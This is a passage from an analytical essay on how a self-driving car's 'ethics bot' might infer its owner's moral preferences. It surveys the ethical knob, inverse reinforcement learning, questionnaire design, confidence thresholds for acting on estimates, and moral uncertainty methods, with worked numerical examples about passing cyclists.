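None of these people were choosing how a car should drive, and laypeople may find kidney allocation especially unfamiliar. But Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgements about sacrificing some people to save others, as in a trolley case. The kidney studies also lasted only about two weeks, far less than the ten years that many people keep a car.

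### One record, several explanations

Suppose an owner's values never change and the bot has a perfect record of everything she does. It still could not work out her values from the record alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by separating conduct into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives the value a person places on each action in each situation. A planner, *p*, turns those values into actions, and includes all the person's haste, bias and mistakes. If π is what the person does in every situation, then

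*p*(*R*) = π

The software observes a person's conduct, π, and has to infer their values, *R*, without knowing the planner, *p*, that turns values into conduct. Any conduct is compatible with any values, because some planner produces π regardless of *R*. Even a complete record of conduct therefore rules out no values, and a longer record of the same kind cannot help.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not solve the problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person values nothing and acts automatically. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A third is that she wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. A sensible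 account, with ordinary values and ordinary failings, takes longer to describe. This part of their argument is less formal than the proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

For example, data from her old car show that the driver in the first table drove with an average gap of 0.9 seconds, or 25 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. At least three things could explain this short gap.

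| Explanation | Weight she gives her own risk compared with other people's | Her error | Gap she thinks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | Equal | Acts against her own judgement when rushed | 2 seconds |
| Poor judgement of distance | Equal | Sees 25 metres as 50 | 1.8 seconds |
| Indifference to others | Three times as much | None | 0.9 seconds |

The law would stop a bot from copying a dangerous gap, but the bot would also use the record to judge how much she cares about strangers, and apply that judgment when passing a cyclist. Her own weighting puts the car in position B if she is impatient or misjudges distance, and in position A if she is indifferent.

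Records of how she passes cyclists would not settle it either. Let *k* be the weight she gives her own risk, as before, and suppose she perceives only a fraction *m* of the cyclist's danger. The weighted risk then seems to her to be 4*m* + *k* in position A and *m* + 3*k* in position B, so she chooses A whenever *k* ÷ *m* is greater than 1.5. Because her choices depend only on this ratio, even millions of passes could not separate *k* from *m*. A ratio of 3 could equally mean that she sees the danger clearly and gives her own risk three times the weight, or that she weighs both risks the same and notices only a third of the cyclist's danger. A car with good sensors would not share her misperception, so it would need *k* by itself.

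The defender can point out that people infer one another's values from conduct every day. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and explain that people can do this because they share assumptions about how others think and make mistakes. If a driver brakes hard and drops back after a near miss, a passenger assumes that she had misjudged the gap. A bot's designers could build in such assumptions, perhaps supported by research on how well drivers judge distance. Those assumptions would then partly determine which values the bot attributes to its owner, and they could not come from her records alone.

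A program can also predict somebody's choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) criticises earlier work for checking whether a program reaches the same moral judgements as people, but not whether it reaches them in the same way. As long as the driver above stays in her old car, all three explanations predict the same gap. They predict different gaps when a car with different failings takes over, which is when the bot has to use them.

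### What instability does and doesn't rule out

Some people have firm views. In the simulator study by Faulhaber and colleagues, a single personal threshold for self-sacrifice accounted for all but about 5 per cent of the trials, although each participant made only six such choices. On each of Boerstler and colleagues' contested kidney pairs, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer. An ethics bot could serve these people best. On the easy pairs, nearly everyone answered consistently and chose the same option, so a shared default would satisfy them without a bot.

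People whose answers change over time can still differ from one another in ways that a program can learn. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models fitted to one person's choices over two weeks outperformed models fitted to groups. Keswani and colleagues' personal networks made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's answers, even for the least stable participants. All these programs learned from people's answers to the kind of question they had to predict, so the results support inferring views from such answers more than from indirect evidence such as receipts.

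Instability is also a problem for direct questioning. A questionnaire filled in once at the dealership might capture little more than the owner's mood that afternoon. Her answers to close cases are the best evidence of where she draws the line, but Boerstler and colleagues found that people waver most on those cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) adds that the benefit of having a program choose the most informative questions depends on how much a person's answers vary. Years of records would average out passing moods better than one questionnaire, which would be an advantage for the bot if the records had more to do with driving.

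It would also be unfair to expect a bot to predict answers that its owner does not repeat. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a question with two possible answers 86 per cent of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A bot that always predicted her usual answer would be right 86 per cent of the time, slightly more often than her own answers match each other, but no bot could do better without knowing what makes her waver. If the most common answer among all owners matched hers 60 per cent of the time and the bot's predictions matched 70 per cent of the time, the bot would have gained 10 of the 26 points available between 60 and 86.

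This limit applies to predicting what she will say, not what she would endorse after reflection, because a person can be perfectly consistent without having thought the matter through. A driver who has always underestimated braking distances might answer "one second" ten times out of ten, then abandon that answer after one demonstration on a wet track.

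## Asking the person, and learning from how they drive

Purchases and memberships are weak evidence of a person's ethical views about driving, so designers can look for evidence more directly related to the decision the car must make. To learn how much room an owner thinks cyclists should have, a manufacturer could let her set the distance, ask her about particular cases, or record how she passes cyclists when she is driving.

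### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a dial that lets a car's passenger choose its ethics setting. The paper cites the philosopher Jason Millar, who argues that machines already carry out moral choices on people's behalf and that users, not designers, should keep responsibility for those choices. Millar also discusses a dying patient who wants her doctor to switch off her implanted defibrillator so that it doesn't shock her at the moment of death. Her claim to decide is especially strong because the shocks would hurt only her, whereas a car's settings also affect people outside it.

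Contissa and colleagues add a legal reason. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people escaping serious danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is not in danger, so courts may refuse him the defence. The defence may still protect a passenger who chose the setting, because her own life is at stake.

The simplest knob has three positions. The car always sacrifices its passengers to save others in the altruistic position, always protects its passengers in the egoistic position, and minimises deaths in the impartial position. These rules are for cases where it is certain who will die. For uncertain cases, Contissa and colleagues make the knob continuous. Its position, *x*, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight on anyone else's. The car multiplies each risk by the weight on the life at stake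 and chooses the option with the lower result.

In their example, *x* is 0.6. Swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and staying on course would kill someone outside the car with a probability of 0.9. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the outsider's risk were 0.7, the weighted risk of staying on course would be 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car would.

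The knob directly gives the ratio missing from the owner's donation record. In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, that ratio was *k*, the weight she gives her own risk compared with the cyclist's, and *k* equals *x* ÷ (1 − *x*).

| Knob position (*x*) | Weight on her own risk (*k*) | Position when passing the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | B, further out |
| 0.50 | 1 | B, further out |
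| 0.60 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | A, close to the cyclist |
| 0.95 | 19 | A, close to the cyclist |
| 0.99 | 99 | A, close to the cyclist |

Small turns of the knob have much larger effects near the top of the scale. Turning it from 0.50 to 0.60 raises *k* by half, but turning it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises *k* fivefold. At 0.99, as Contissa and colleagues point out, the car would kill somebody for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk of death. Few owners would guess these effects from the knob's position, so a manufacturer would have to show them what the car would do at each setting. Contissa and colleagues expect the law to limit how selfish a setting can be.

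An owner can also turn the knob for a particular journey, for example when her daughter is in the back seat. But the knob covers only trade-offs between people inside and outside the car. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can stay on course, with a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. Staying on course minimises expected deaths (0.9 against 1.8), but a rule inspired by Rawls would require the car to swerve, because that minimises the risk to whoever is worst off (0.6 against 0.9). They find this rule counterintuitive, since someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would have a 45 per cent chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5 per cent chance if it didn't. An owner who preferred the Rawlsian rule would need a second knob to select it.

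### Driving profiles already on sale

Many cars with adaptive cruise control let the driver choose a following distance. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), lets the driver choose a speed profile. By October 2025 the profiles ranged from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. Tesla described Mad Max in its release notes as having higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry.

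The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, said in October that it was seeking information from Tesla about Mad Max, and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month it had opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and broken other traffic rules. In 2022 Tesla had recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a feature that let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. Manufacturers can sell cars with a choice of driving styles, but regulators may object when an option involves breaking the law.

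These profiles are poor ethics settings, even though they change the risks that other people face. An owner who picks Hurry shows that she wants to arrive sooner, perhaps only because she is late today. The profile combines speed with lane changes, so she can't ask for both a fast motorway journey and extra room for cyclists. She also can't tell from the name how much extra risk pedestrians would face or how many minutes she would save.

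### Estimating an owner's weights from a few cases

A program can ask an owner to decide cases instead of choosing a number, then work out the weights that best explain her answers. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents such a program for the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

The program counts who would survive each outcome, then converts those counts into 18 abstract features. Two elderly men and an elderly woman, for example, become three old people, two males and one female. An answer about elderly men therefore also provides information about elderly women.

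Each person has a weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results gives the value of an outcome. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

probability of choosing to swerve = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵁ)

Suppose a visitor's weights are 1 for each person saved, a further 0.6 if that person is a child, and −0.5 if that person is crossing against the lights. Swerving would save a child crossing against the lights, worth 1.1, and staying on course would save an adult crossing legally, worth 1.0. The difference of 0.1 gives a 52.5 per cent probability that she chooses to swerve. If the child were crossing legally, the difference would be 0.6 and the probability about 65 per cent.

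Eight answers, each a choice between two outcomes, aren't enough to determine a person's 18 weights, so the program treats each person as a member of a group whose weights vary around a shared average. It estimates the average, how much people differ on each weight, and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, one answer about an infant shifts the estimate for both. The estimate for each person starts at the group's average and moves away from it as they answer more questions.

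To test this, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The full model predicted more accurately than a version that gave everybody the same weights, so eight answers contained some usable information about individuals. It also did better than a version that fitted each person separately, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. The model was always fitted to eight answers per person, so the experiment does not show how well it would do with fewer or more.

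The time people take to answer may also be informative. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 American visitors, people answered more slowly when the model's estimated probability of swerving was near 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest using response time in the estimate, since a quick answer implies that the person valued the two outcomes very differently. In a car showroom, a slow answer might also mean that the person was interrupted.

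The test used answers to some crash dilemmas to predict answers to others. Kim and colleagues propose, as future work, testing whether weights learned in one setting hold in another. The Etzionis' proposal depends on weights learned from shopping also holding for driving, but a program that asks people about driving doesn't need that assumption.

### Choosing the next question

A program can learn more from each answer if it chooses each question based on the earlier answers. To estimate *k*, it could show an owner passes with different thresholds. The threshold is the risk that position B spares the cyclist divided by the risk that B adds for the owner, and she will want position A when her *k* is above it.

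Suppose her *k* is between 0.25 and 4. The program first shows her a pass with a threshold of 1, and she picks A, so *k* is above 1. She then picks B at a threshold of 2, A at 1.4 and B at 1.7. These four answers put *k* between 1.4 and 1.7. A fixed list would have needed 15 questions to be as precise.

The program may not need all four questions. The first two answers place *k* between 1 and 2, which is enough to decide every pass whose threshold lies outside that range. If few passes on her usual roads have thresholds between 1 and 2, a third question would hardly change how the car drives.

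This procedure works only if she answers consistently, which people often fail to do in close cases. A single slip would send the search in the wrong direction, so a better program keeps a probability for every possible *k*. If she gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, roughly as people did on the contested kidney pairs, one answer changes even odds to about 6 to 1. A second matching answer makes them about 38 to 1 if her slips are independent, so repeating a question can be more useful than asking a finer one.

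### A design from elder care

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn describes a fuller process for fitting a machine to one person's morality. She designs software for a robot that helps a physically frail but mentally capable person live at home. If the person hasn't moved for a while, for example, the robot has to decide how soon and how insistently to check on her. Someone afraid of falling may welcome the interruption, while someone who values her independence highly may resent it.

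The design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care to find out which values matter to them, and discuss the answers in focus groups. The discussion is meant to catch distorted preferences, such as those of people who think they deserve little because they are old.
2. They write scenarios from daily care in which those values conflict, such as privacy against health.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form that the robot can use to recognise and weigh the values.
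4. The user chooses between options in the scenarios. The robot builds a profile of her values from these choices and keeps adjusting it as she comments on its decisions.

Misselhorn adds in *Machine Ethics in Care* that the user must be able to override the robot at any point. She calls the result a moral avatar, an extension of the user's moral character.

When she wrote, nobody had built the system she proposed, so there is no measure of how accurate its profiles would be. The first two steps of her design would still be useful for cars. Before writing any questions, a manufacturer would interview owners, cyclists and pedestrians about what matters to them in ordinary traffic. The interviews might reveal concerns that engineers had missed, such as how frightening a legal but close pass feels.

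The fourth step is harder to transfer to cars. A person knows whether a robot has pestered her, but a car's owner may not notice how close the car came to a cyclist, so her silence is weak evidence that she approves. Misselhorn herself opposes extending the design to cars, because their decisions affect many people besides the user. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) argues that generally binding rules should govern cars instead.

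Misselhorn also describes a system by the Andersons that needed very few judgements. It dealt with whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade her. The Andersons scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. If a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, and the likely complications are not too serious, accepting her decision might score +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good, while trying again might score −1, +1 and +1. The scheme produced 18 kinds of case. From experts' judgements on four of them, a program derived a rule that gave the correct answer in the other 14.

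Four judgements were enough partly because the problem had only three dimensions and the experts' answers fitted a simple rule. Owners will be less consistent, but the result suggests that the number of questions needed depends more on how many considerations a decision involves than on how many situations may arise. Passing a cyclist, for example, mainly involves the risks to the cyclist, the owner and oncoming drivers, and the time lost.

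### How many answers are enough

The Etzionis doubt that people will answer many questions, particularly if every device in the house has its own menu. A few answers could be enough, depending on how much each one reveals.

In an invented example, owners want cars to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. One owner's answers scatter around her view with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, because she misjudges the pictures or changes her mind. As in Kim and colleagues' model, the program combines her answers with the group's average. If the owners' views and her answers both follow bell curves, the best estimate after *n* answers gives the average of her answers a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) and the group's average the remaining weight. The 4 is the variance of her answers divided by the variance between owners (0.16 ÷ 0.04).

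The second column below shows the estimate for an owner whose answers average 1.9 metres. The other columns show how well the method would work across all owners.

| Answers from each owner | Estimate for this owner | Correlation between estimates and owners' views | Owners placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 m | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.58 m | 0.45 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.70 m | 0.71 | 75% |
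| 8 | 1.77 m | 0.82 | 80% |
| 12 | 1.80 m | 0.87 | 83% |
| 36 | 1.86 m | 0.95 | 90% |

The example deliberately puts questionnaires at a disadvantage by assuming that any two of an owner's answers correlate at only 0.2. The earlier calculation assumed the same consistency in her driving preferences and found that even an unlimited purchase history correlated with her average preference at 0.25 at most. A correlation of 0.25 would place about 58 per cent of owners on the correct side of the median. On these assumptions, software would learn more about an owner's driving preferences from one question about cyclists than from everything she has ever bought.

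Eight questions at half a minute each would take four minutes. By October 2017 the Moral Machine had collected over 30 million answers from over 3 million people, or about ten each, so plenty of people will answer that many questions without being paid. Those volunteers presumably found the dilemmas entertaining, and buyers at a dealership may be less patient. But if an owner skips the questions, the software can keep using the group's average for her, and even two answers would improve its estimate of her views.

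The Etzionis are right that the total number of questions could become unmanageable. Eight questions for each of ten devices would be 80, and answers about cyclists can't be reused for a thermostat. But most household devices impose no risk on strangers, so their makers could rely on defaults and leave the questions to carmakers. The Etzionis also worried that people would ignore most of a long list. Asking about a few quantities at a time would make that less likely.

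Asking more questions won't correct a fault that all the questions share. If each one forces a choice between two lane positions, an owner who would rather wait behind the cyclist can't say so. Few people can picture a risk of 4 in a million, so the program could instead give the number of serious injuries to expect over ten million passes. That wording is easier to grasp, but it may prompt her to answer as if she were setting a policy for everyone, so the question has to make clear whether it is about her own car.

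### Learning weights from driving

Software could record how an owner drives instead of asking her questions. Everyday driving would provide many examples, since a commuter who passes five cyclists each workday passes more than a thousand a year. Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a car would need several lifetimes to learn ethics this way, but they are thinking of crashes, which are much rarer.

The Etzionis mention two cars that learned ordinary driving from little training. A Carnegie Mellon vehicle could drive on a highway after a human driver trained it for two or three minutes, and an NVIDIA car learned from 72 hours of recorded driving. They object that learning to stay in lane is very different from learning that one must take special care around a cyclist. A program that copies a driver's steering does learn only what she tends to do.

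Inverse reinforcement learning, a more ambitious method, starts with behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. For each pass, the program lists the positions the driver could have taken and estimates the risks of each. It assumes she is more likely to choose positions that score higher on her own weights, then finds the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. When she has two positions to choose from, the method can use the same formula as Kim and colleagues' model, with manoeuvres in place of answers.

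Suppose a driver passes 100 cyclists on roads like the one in the original example, where position B spares the cyclist a risk of 3 in a million and adds 2 in a million to her own. She takes position A, close to the cyclist, 27 times. On other roads, B spares the cyclist only 2 in a million and still adds 2 to her own risk, and there she takes A in 73 passes out of 100. If *b* measures how closely she follows her own weights, the formula gives

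*b* × (2*k* − 3) = −1 and *b* × (2*k* − 2) = 1

The right-hand sides are the values of *U* at which the formula gives 27 and 73 per cent. The solution is *b* = 2 and *k* = 1.25, so she appears to count her own risk a quarter more heavily than a cyclist's. If she passes five cyclists a day, the 200 passes would take 40 days.

The main weakness is that driving reflects skill, habit and lapses as well as values. The program can treat occasional lapses as random variation, which lowers *b* and leaves *k* roughly correct, but it can't do this with a constant fault. One new driver may pass close to cyclists because she can't judge the width of her car, and another because her instructor taught her to keep left. As before, a driver who always underestimates the danger to cyclists will appear to care less about them than she does.

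Comparing how the same driver behaves in different situations can remove part of this error. If she leaves adults one metre and children 1.4 metres, she probably wants to give children more room, even if she misjudges every distance by a third. Her position on empty roads would also show how much she wanders in the lane. Both checks help show what she responds to, but not how much room she thinks is right.

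Simulators give researchers more control, because they can set the risks and change one thing at a time. *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2019) presents an open-source platform for such experiments, built on the driving simulator CARLA. The car accelerates by itself, the participant can only swerve left or right, and invisible barriers can ensure that she hits someone or something. The software records the victim's age, sex and traits such as pregnancy or disability. The paper reports no results from participants and leaves applying inverse reinforcement learning to the data for future work.

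Those recordings would be little help in studying everyday driving, since the participant can't brake, wait or leave more room. But CARLA also supplies the car's position, speed and acceleration. Researchers could remove the barriers, let the participant use the pedals again and measure how much space she leaves cyclists as the oncoming traffic varies. They could also display the risk of each position to test whether a driver passes closely because she underestimates the danger.

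The records of the owner's driving stop when the car takes over. After that, the main evidence is her corrections, such as braking or telling the car to move out. These at least concern the car's driving rather than hers. But they are also ambiguous, because an owner who brakes as the car passes close to a cyclist may be afraid for herself rather than for the cyclist.

People also don't necessarily want a car that drives as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), a driving simulator study by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, found that participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They favoured the style they mistakenly believed was theirs. Unlike the golfer's claim about church, their inaccurate picture of their own driving was a better guide to what they wanted from the car than their actual driving was.

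## How a car should act on an uncertain estimate

Even an owner's answers give only an estimate of her ethical view, and her purchases give a much worse one. Designers can look for better evidence, or accept that the estimate is weak and limit what the car does with it. The limits should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

### How sure the car has to be

Suppose every car has a common default, and the bot infers that this owner wants something else. Following the inference gains 1 unit over the default if it is right and loses *c* units if it is wrong. If the probability that it is right is *p*, the expected gain is

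*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Acting on an estimate is better on average than keeping to the default only when *p*, the probability that the estimate is right, is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a mistake divided by the benefit from a success. If the harm and benefit are equal, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, so a car that is 60 per cent sure should act. If the harm is twice the benefit, the threshold is about 67 per cent and the same car should keep to the default. When *c* is 20, the threshold is about 95 per cent.

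For air conditioning, *c* is probably close to 1, because a wrong guess only leaves the owner a little too warm. But passing closer to a cyclist puts the cyclist at extra risk whether or not the bot has understood the owner. Suppose a correct inference benefits the owner by 1, a wrong one harms her by 1, and the change harms other people by *h* on the same scale. A correct inference then produces a net gain of 1 − *h*, and a wrong one a net loss of 1 + *h*. This makes *c* equal to (1 + *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*), so the confidence needed is (1 + *h*) ÷ 2.

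| Harm to other people (*h*) | *c* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 95% |
| 1 or more | none | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the car should keep to the default even if the bot's estimate is certain, because the harm to others is at least as great as the value of giving the owner what she wants.

The rule is more lenient when a change helps other people. If *h* is −0.5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, so fairly weak evidence could justify giving cyclists more room where this doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. But if the extra room does that much good, the default should probably include it already.

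The rule leaves out several things. It puts an owner's wishes and a stranger's injury on one scale, which somebody has to choose. It treats each pass separately, although a bot that has misread its owner will repeat the mistake on every pass. It also compares only two actions, but Roff explains that a car makes a series of decisions and revises its estimates as it goes. The car could, for example, stay behind the cyclist until the road widens and the choice no longer matters.

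A car can also adjust only part of the way toward what an owner's score suggests. In the earlier example, owners wanted to leave cyclists 1.5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Suppose a score from an owner's records correlates with her view at 0.06, and her score is two standard deviations above average. The best estimate of the room she wants is 2.4 centimetres more than average (0.06 × 2 × 20). An adjustment that small would do little harm or good.

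### Asking the owner to confirm

The bot could show the owner its guess before a journey and let her accept or change it. Checking one proposal is less work than filling in a menu.

An owner's acceptance is stronger evidence that a proposal is right if she would usually reject a wrong one. Suppose the bot's proposals are right 60 per cent of the time, and owners accept 95 per cent of the correct ones. If they also accept 90 per cent of the wrong ones, an accepted proposal has a 61 per cent chance of being right, so asking adds almost no information. If they accept only 10 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance is 93 per cent.

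The Etzionis' own evidence that most people keep the default they are given suggests that many owners would accept wrong proposals. Nearly all the Moral Machine visitors who saw estimates of their preferences adjusted them, but those visitors had come to think about moral dilemmas and may have been more willing to make changes than a driver who is late for work. A manufacturer could get more informative answers by showing the default and the bot's proposal side by side, with neither selected, and stating what each would mean for the owner and for cyclists.

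The owner can't answer a question during an emergency, so the car has to use its default unless the owner has already confirmed a preference. Even an ordinary pass leaves little time for questions, so the owner has to confirm preferences in advance for types of situations. Intervening later can also be dangerous. Kuilman et al. (2023) ask whether people should be able to stop a car at any time, even in high-speed traffic.

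### Keeping to the default when unsure

Without confirmation, the bot can abstain by leaving the default in place for owners whose views it cannot infer confidently enough. The table shows how many owners would get a personal setting under this policy. It uses the correlations from earlier examples and assumes bell-curve distributions. The default is the average amount of room, and the bot has to decide whether an owner wants more or less than that.

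| Evidence | Correlation with the owner's view | Owners who get a personal setting when *c* is 2 | When *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score from purchase records | 0.06 | None | None |
| Unlimited purchase history, at best | 0.25 | 10% | None |
| One answer about cyclists | 0.45 | 39% | 0.1% |
| Four answers | 0.71 | 67% | 10% |
| Twelve answers | 0.87 | 80% | 34% |

With strict thresholds, a bot that relies on purchases would never act. Even after twelve direct answers, two-thirds of owners would keep the default when *c* is 20, mostly because their views are too close to the average for the bot to place them reliably on either side of it. These owners lose little, since the default already nearly suits them.

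The bot can abstain harmlessly only if the car's default behavior is good. In an emergency, a car that does nothing continues in its lane and may hit someone, so designers have to choose the default as carefully as any other setting.

### Keeping the estimate within fixed limits

A car can also use the estimate only to choose among options that already meet ethical limits. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) compare this general approach to driving home, when someone may want to go as fast as possible but laws and social norms limit her speed.

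One system represents preferences as conditional statements, such as preferring red if the car is a convertible. It holds one set of statements for what the person wants and another for ethical priorities, and measures the distance between them. If the two sets are close enough, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise it goes down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

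Suppose the bot infers that an owner's first choice is to pass cyclists at 0.9 metres, followed by 1.2 metres, 1.5 metres and, last, waiting behind them. If the limit rules out passing closer than 1.5 metres, the car passes at 1.5, even if the bot has confused her first two choices. But her preferences could be close to the ethical priorities overall and still include a dangerous one, so a car would also need a limit on each manoeuvre. The maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a limit of this kind.

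The other system Rossi and Mattei describe learns its limits from examples. A parent marks some films as allowed and others as forbidden for a child, and the program learns these limits separately from the child's tastes. The designer can adjust how much weight each gets. This flexibility is useful for films, but in a car any setting that gives some weight to both could let a strong enough preference outweigh a safety limit.

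Limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, but they don't necessarily reduce how sure the bot has to be. If a limit halves both the harm to cyclists and what the owner gains or loses, the ratio between them stays the same, so the bot has to be just as sure as before. Narrow limits make a weak estimate safe largely because little depends on it. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should set the limits, and that choice also affects whether a car may follow its owner's ethics at all.

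### Uncertainty about what is right

Besides the uncertainty in the software's estimate of what the owner believes, the owner and the car's designers may be uncertain about what is right. Asking the owner about her views can resolve only the uncertainty about what she believes.

In an ethics bot, the figure 0.6 beside "minimise total risk" could mean that the bot is 60 per cent sure a person holds this view, or that the person holds it with 60 per cent confidence. In other systems, it could mean that 60 per cent of the public holds it. These meanings are easy to confuse because all of them are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, mostly use such figures for the share of a group that supports a theory, but note that they can also express one person's confidence. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*,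 distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values and allows for uncertain facts, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views.

The best-known method for deciding under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss at length. Choiceworthiness is how good or bad an option is according to a moral theory, and credence is the degree of confidence in that theory. The method multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in the theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

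expected choiceworthiness = sum of (credence in theory × the theory's score for the option)

The parked-van example shows how this would work in a car. Under one theory, a position's score depends on its total risk, which is 5 in a million for A, close to the cyclist, and 5.5 for B, further out. Under another, it depends on the gap between the two people's risks, which is 3 for A and 1.5 for B. The scores are negative because risk is bad. Weighting them by a credence of 0.8 in the first theory and 0.2 in the second gives −4.6 for A and −4.7 for B, so the car chooses A.

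Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim apply this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in a chapter of *Robot ethics 2.0*. A car's programmers must decide how it should act without knowing which moral theory is correct, and weighing several theories keeps them from relying on a single theory that may be wrong. Szabo and Modgil also cite Kyle Bogosian, who in 2017 proposed designing intelligent machines in general to be uncertain about morality, because moral philosophers disagree so widely.

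Later researchers have turned the idea into software. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki) combines the outputs of models based on three ethical theories. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) proposes using people's choices to estimate a small number of groups with distinct moral preferences, then using those groups to represent a machine's moral uncertainty. That approach suits a shared default better than a personal setting, because it treats disagreement across society as the machine's own uncertainty.

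To apply the method on an owner's behalf, the ethics bot would have to infer how confident she is in each of several theories, but her records are weak evidence even of which one she favours most.

### When theories don't share a scale

The main objection to expected choiceworthiness is that different theories may have no common unit. In the parked-van example, nothing establishes that one unit of inequality is as bad as one unit of total risk. If a unit of inequality is twice as bad, A scores −5.2 and B scores −5.0, so the car chooses B even though nobody's credences have changed.

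*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends that method only when moral theories measure how much better one option is than another and those measurements can be compared across theories. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* counts the difficulty of making such comparisons among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

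A common reply is that some theories overlap enough to supply a shared unit. For example, an owner may be unsure whether a cyclist's risk should count the same as hers or twice as much. Both views could give her own risk the same value, so she can measure the cyclist's against it. If she thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, she would count the cyclist's risk 1.5 times as heavily as her own. If she used the cyclist's risk as the unit instead, the figure would be 1.33. The difference would affect few decisions about passing a cyclist. However, a choice between total risk and equality offers no such obvious unit.

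Another reply is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of scores across the available options. In the parked-van example, the car would then choose A for anyone with more than 50 per cent credence in minimising total risk. But the ranking of A and B can depend on which other options are available. Suppose the car could also wait behind the cyclist, at a risk of 0.5 in a million to each person. Both theories rank waiting first, but including it changes the rescaling, so A beats B only if credence in minimising total risk is above 83 per cent. At 80 per cent, B comes second, and the car would choose it if waiting became impossible.

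Voting avoids the problem by using only each theory's ranking of the options, with votes weighted by credence. But it ignores how much is at stake, so a theory on which two positions are almost equally good has as much influence as one on which the difference is grave.

Even with a shared scale, a theory that uses very large numbers can dominate the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot choosing between two rooms. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.99, scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. A theory based on absolute duties, with a credence of 0.01, scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism, which almost everyone supports, favors the left. Szabo and colleagues prove that choosing the option with the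 highest weighted median score prevents this. With only two theories, though, the median follows the theory with more credence.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also change with circumstances. Suppose people in a simulation say that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. On a real road, the car might slide along the wall instead, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil think this extra option makes the passenger's sacrifice admirable but no longer required, which should reduce credence in the theory that demands it. They also give a theory less weight for an option whose consequences the machine can't predict reliably. Because the weights then differ between options, their method can choose an option that every theory ranks below another. They don't regard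 this as a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

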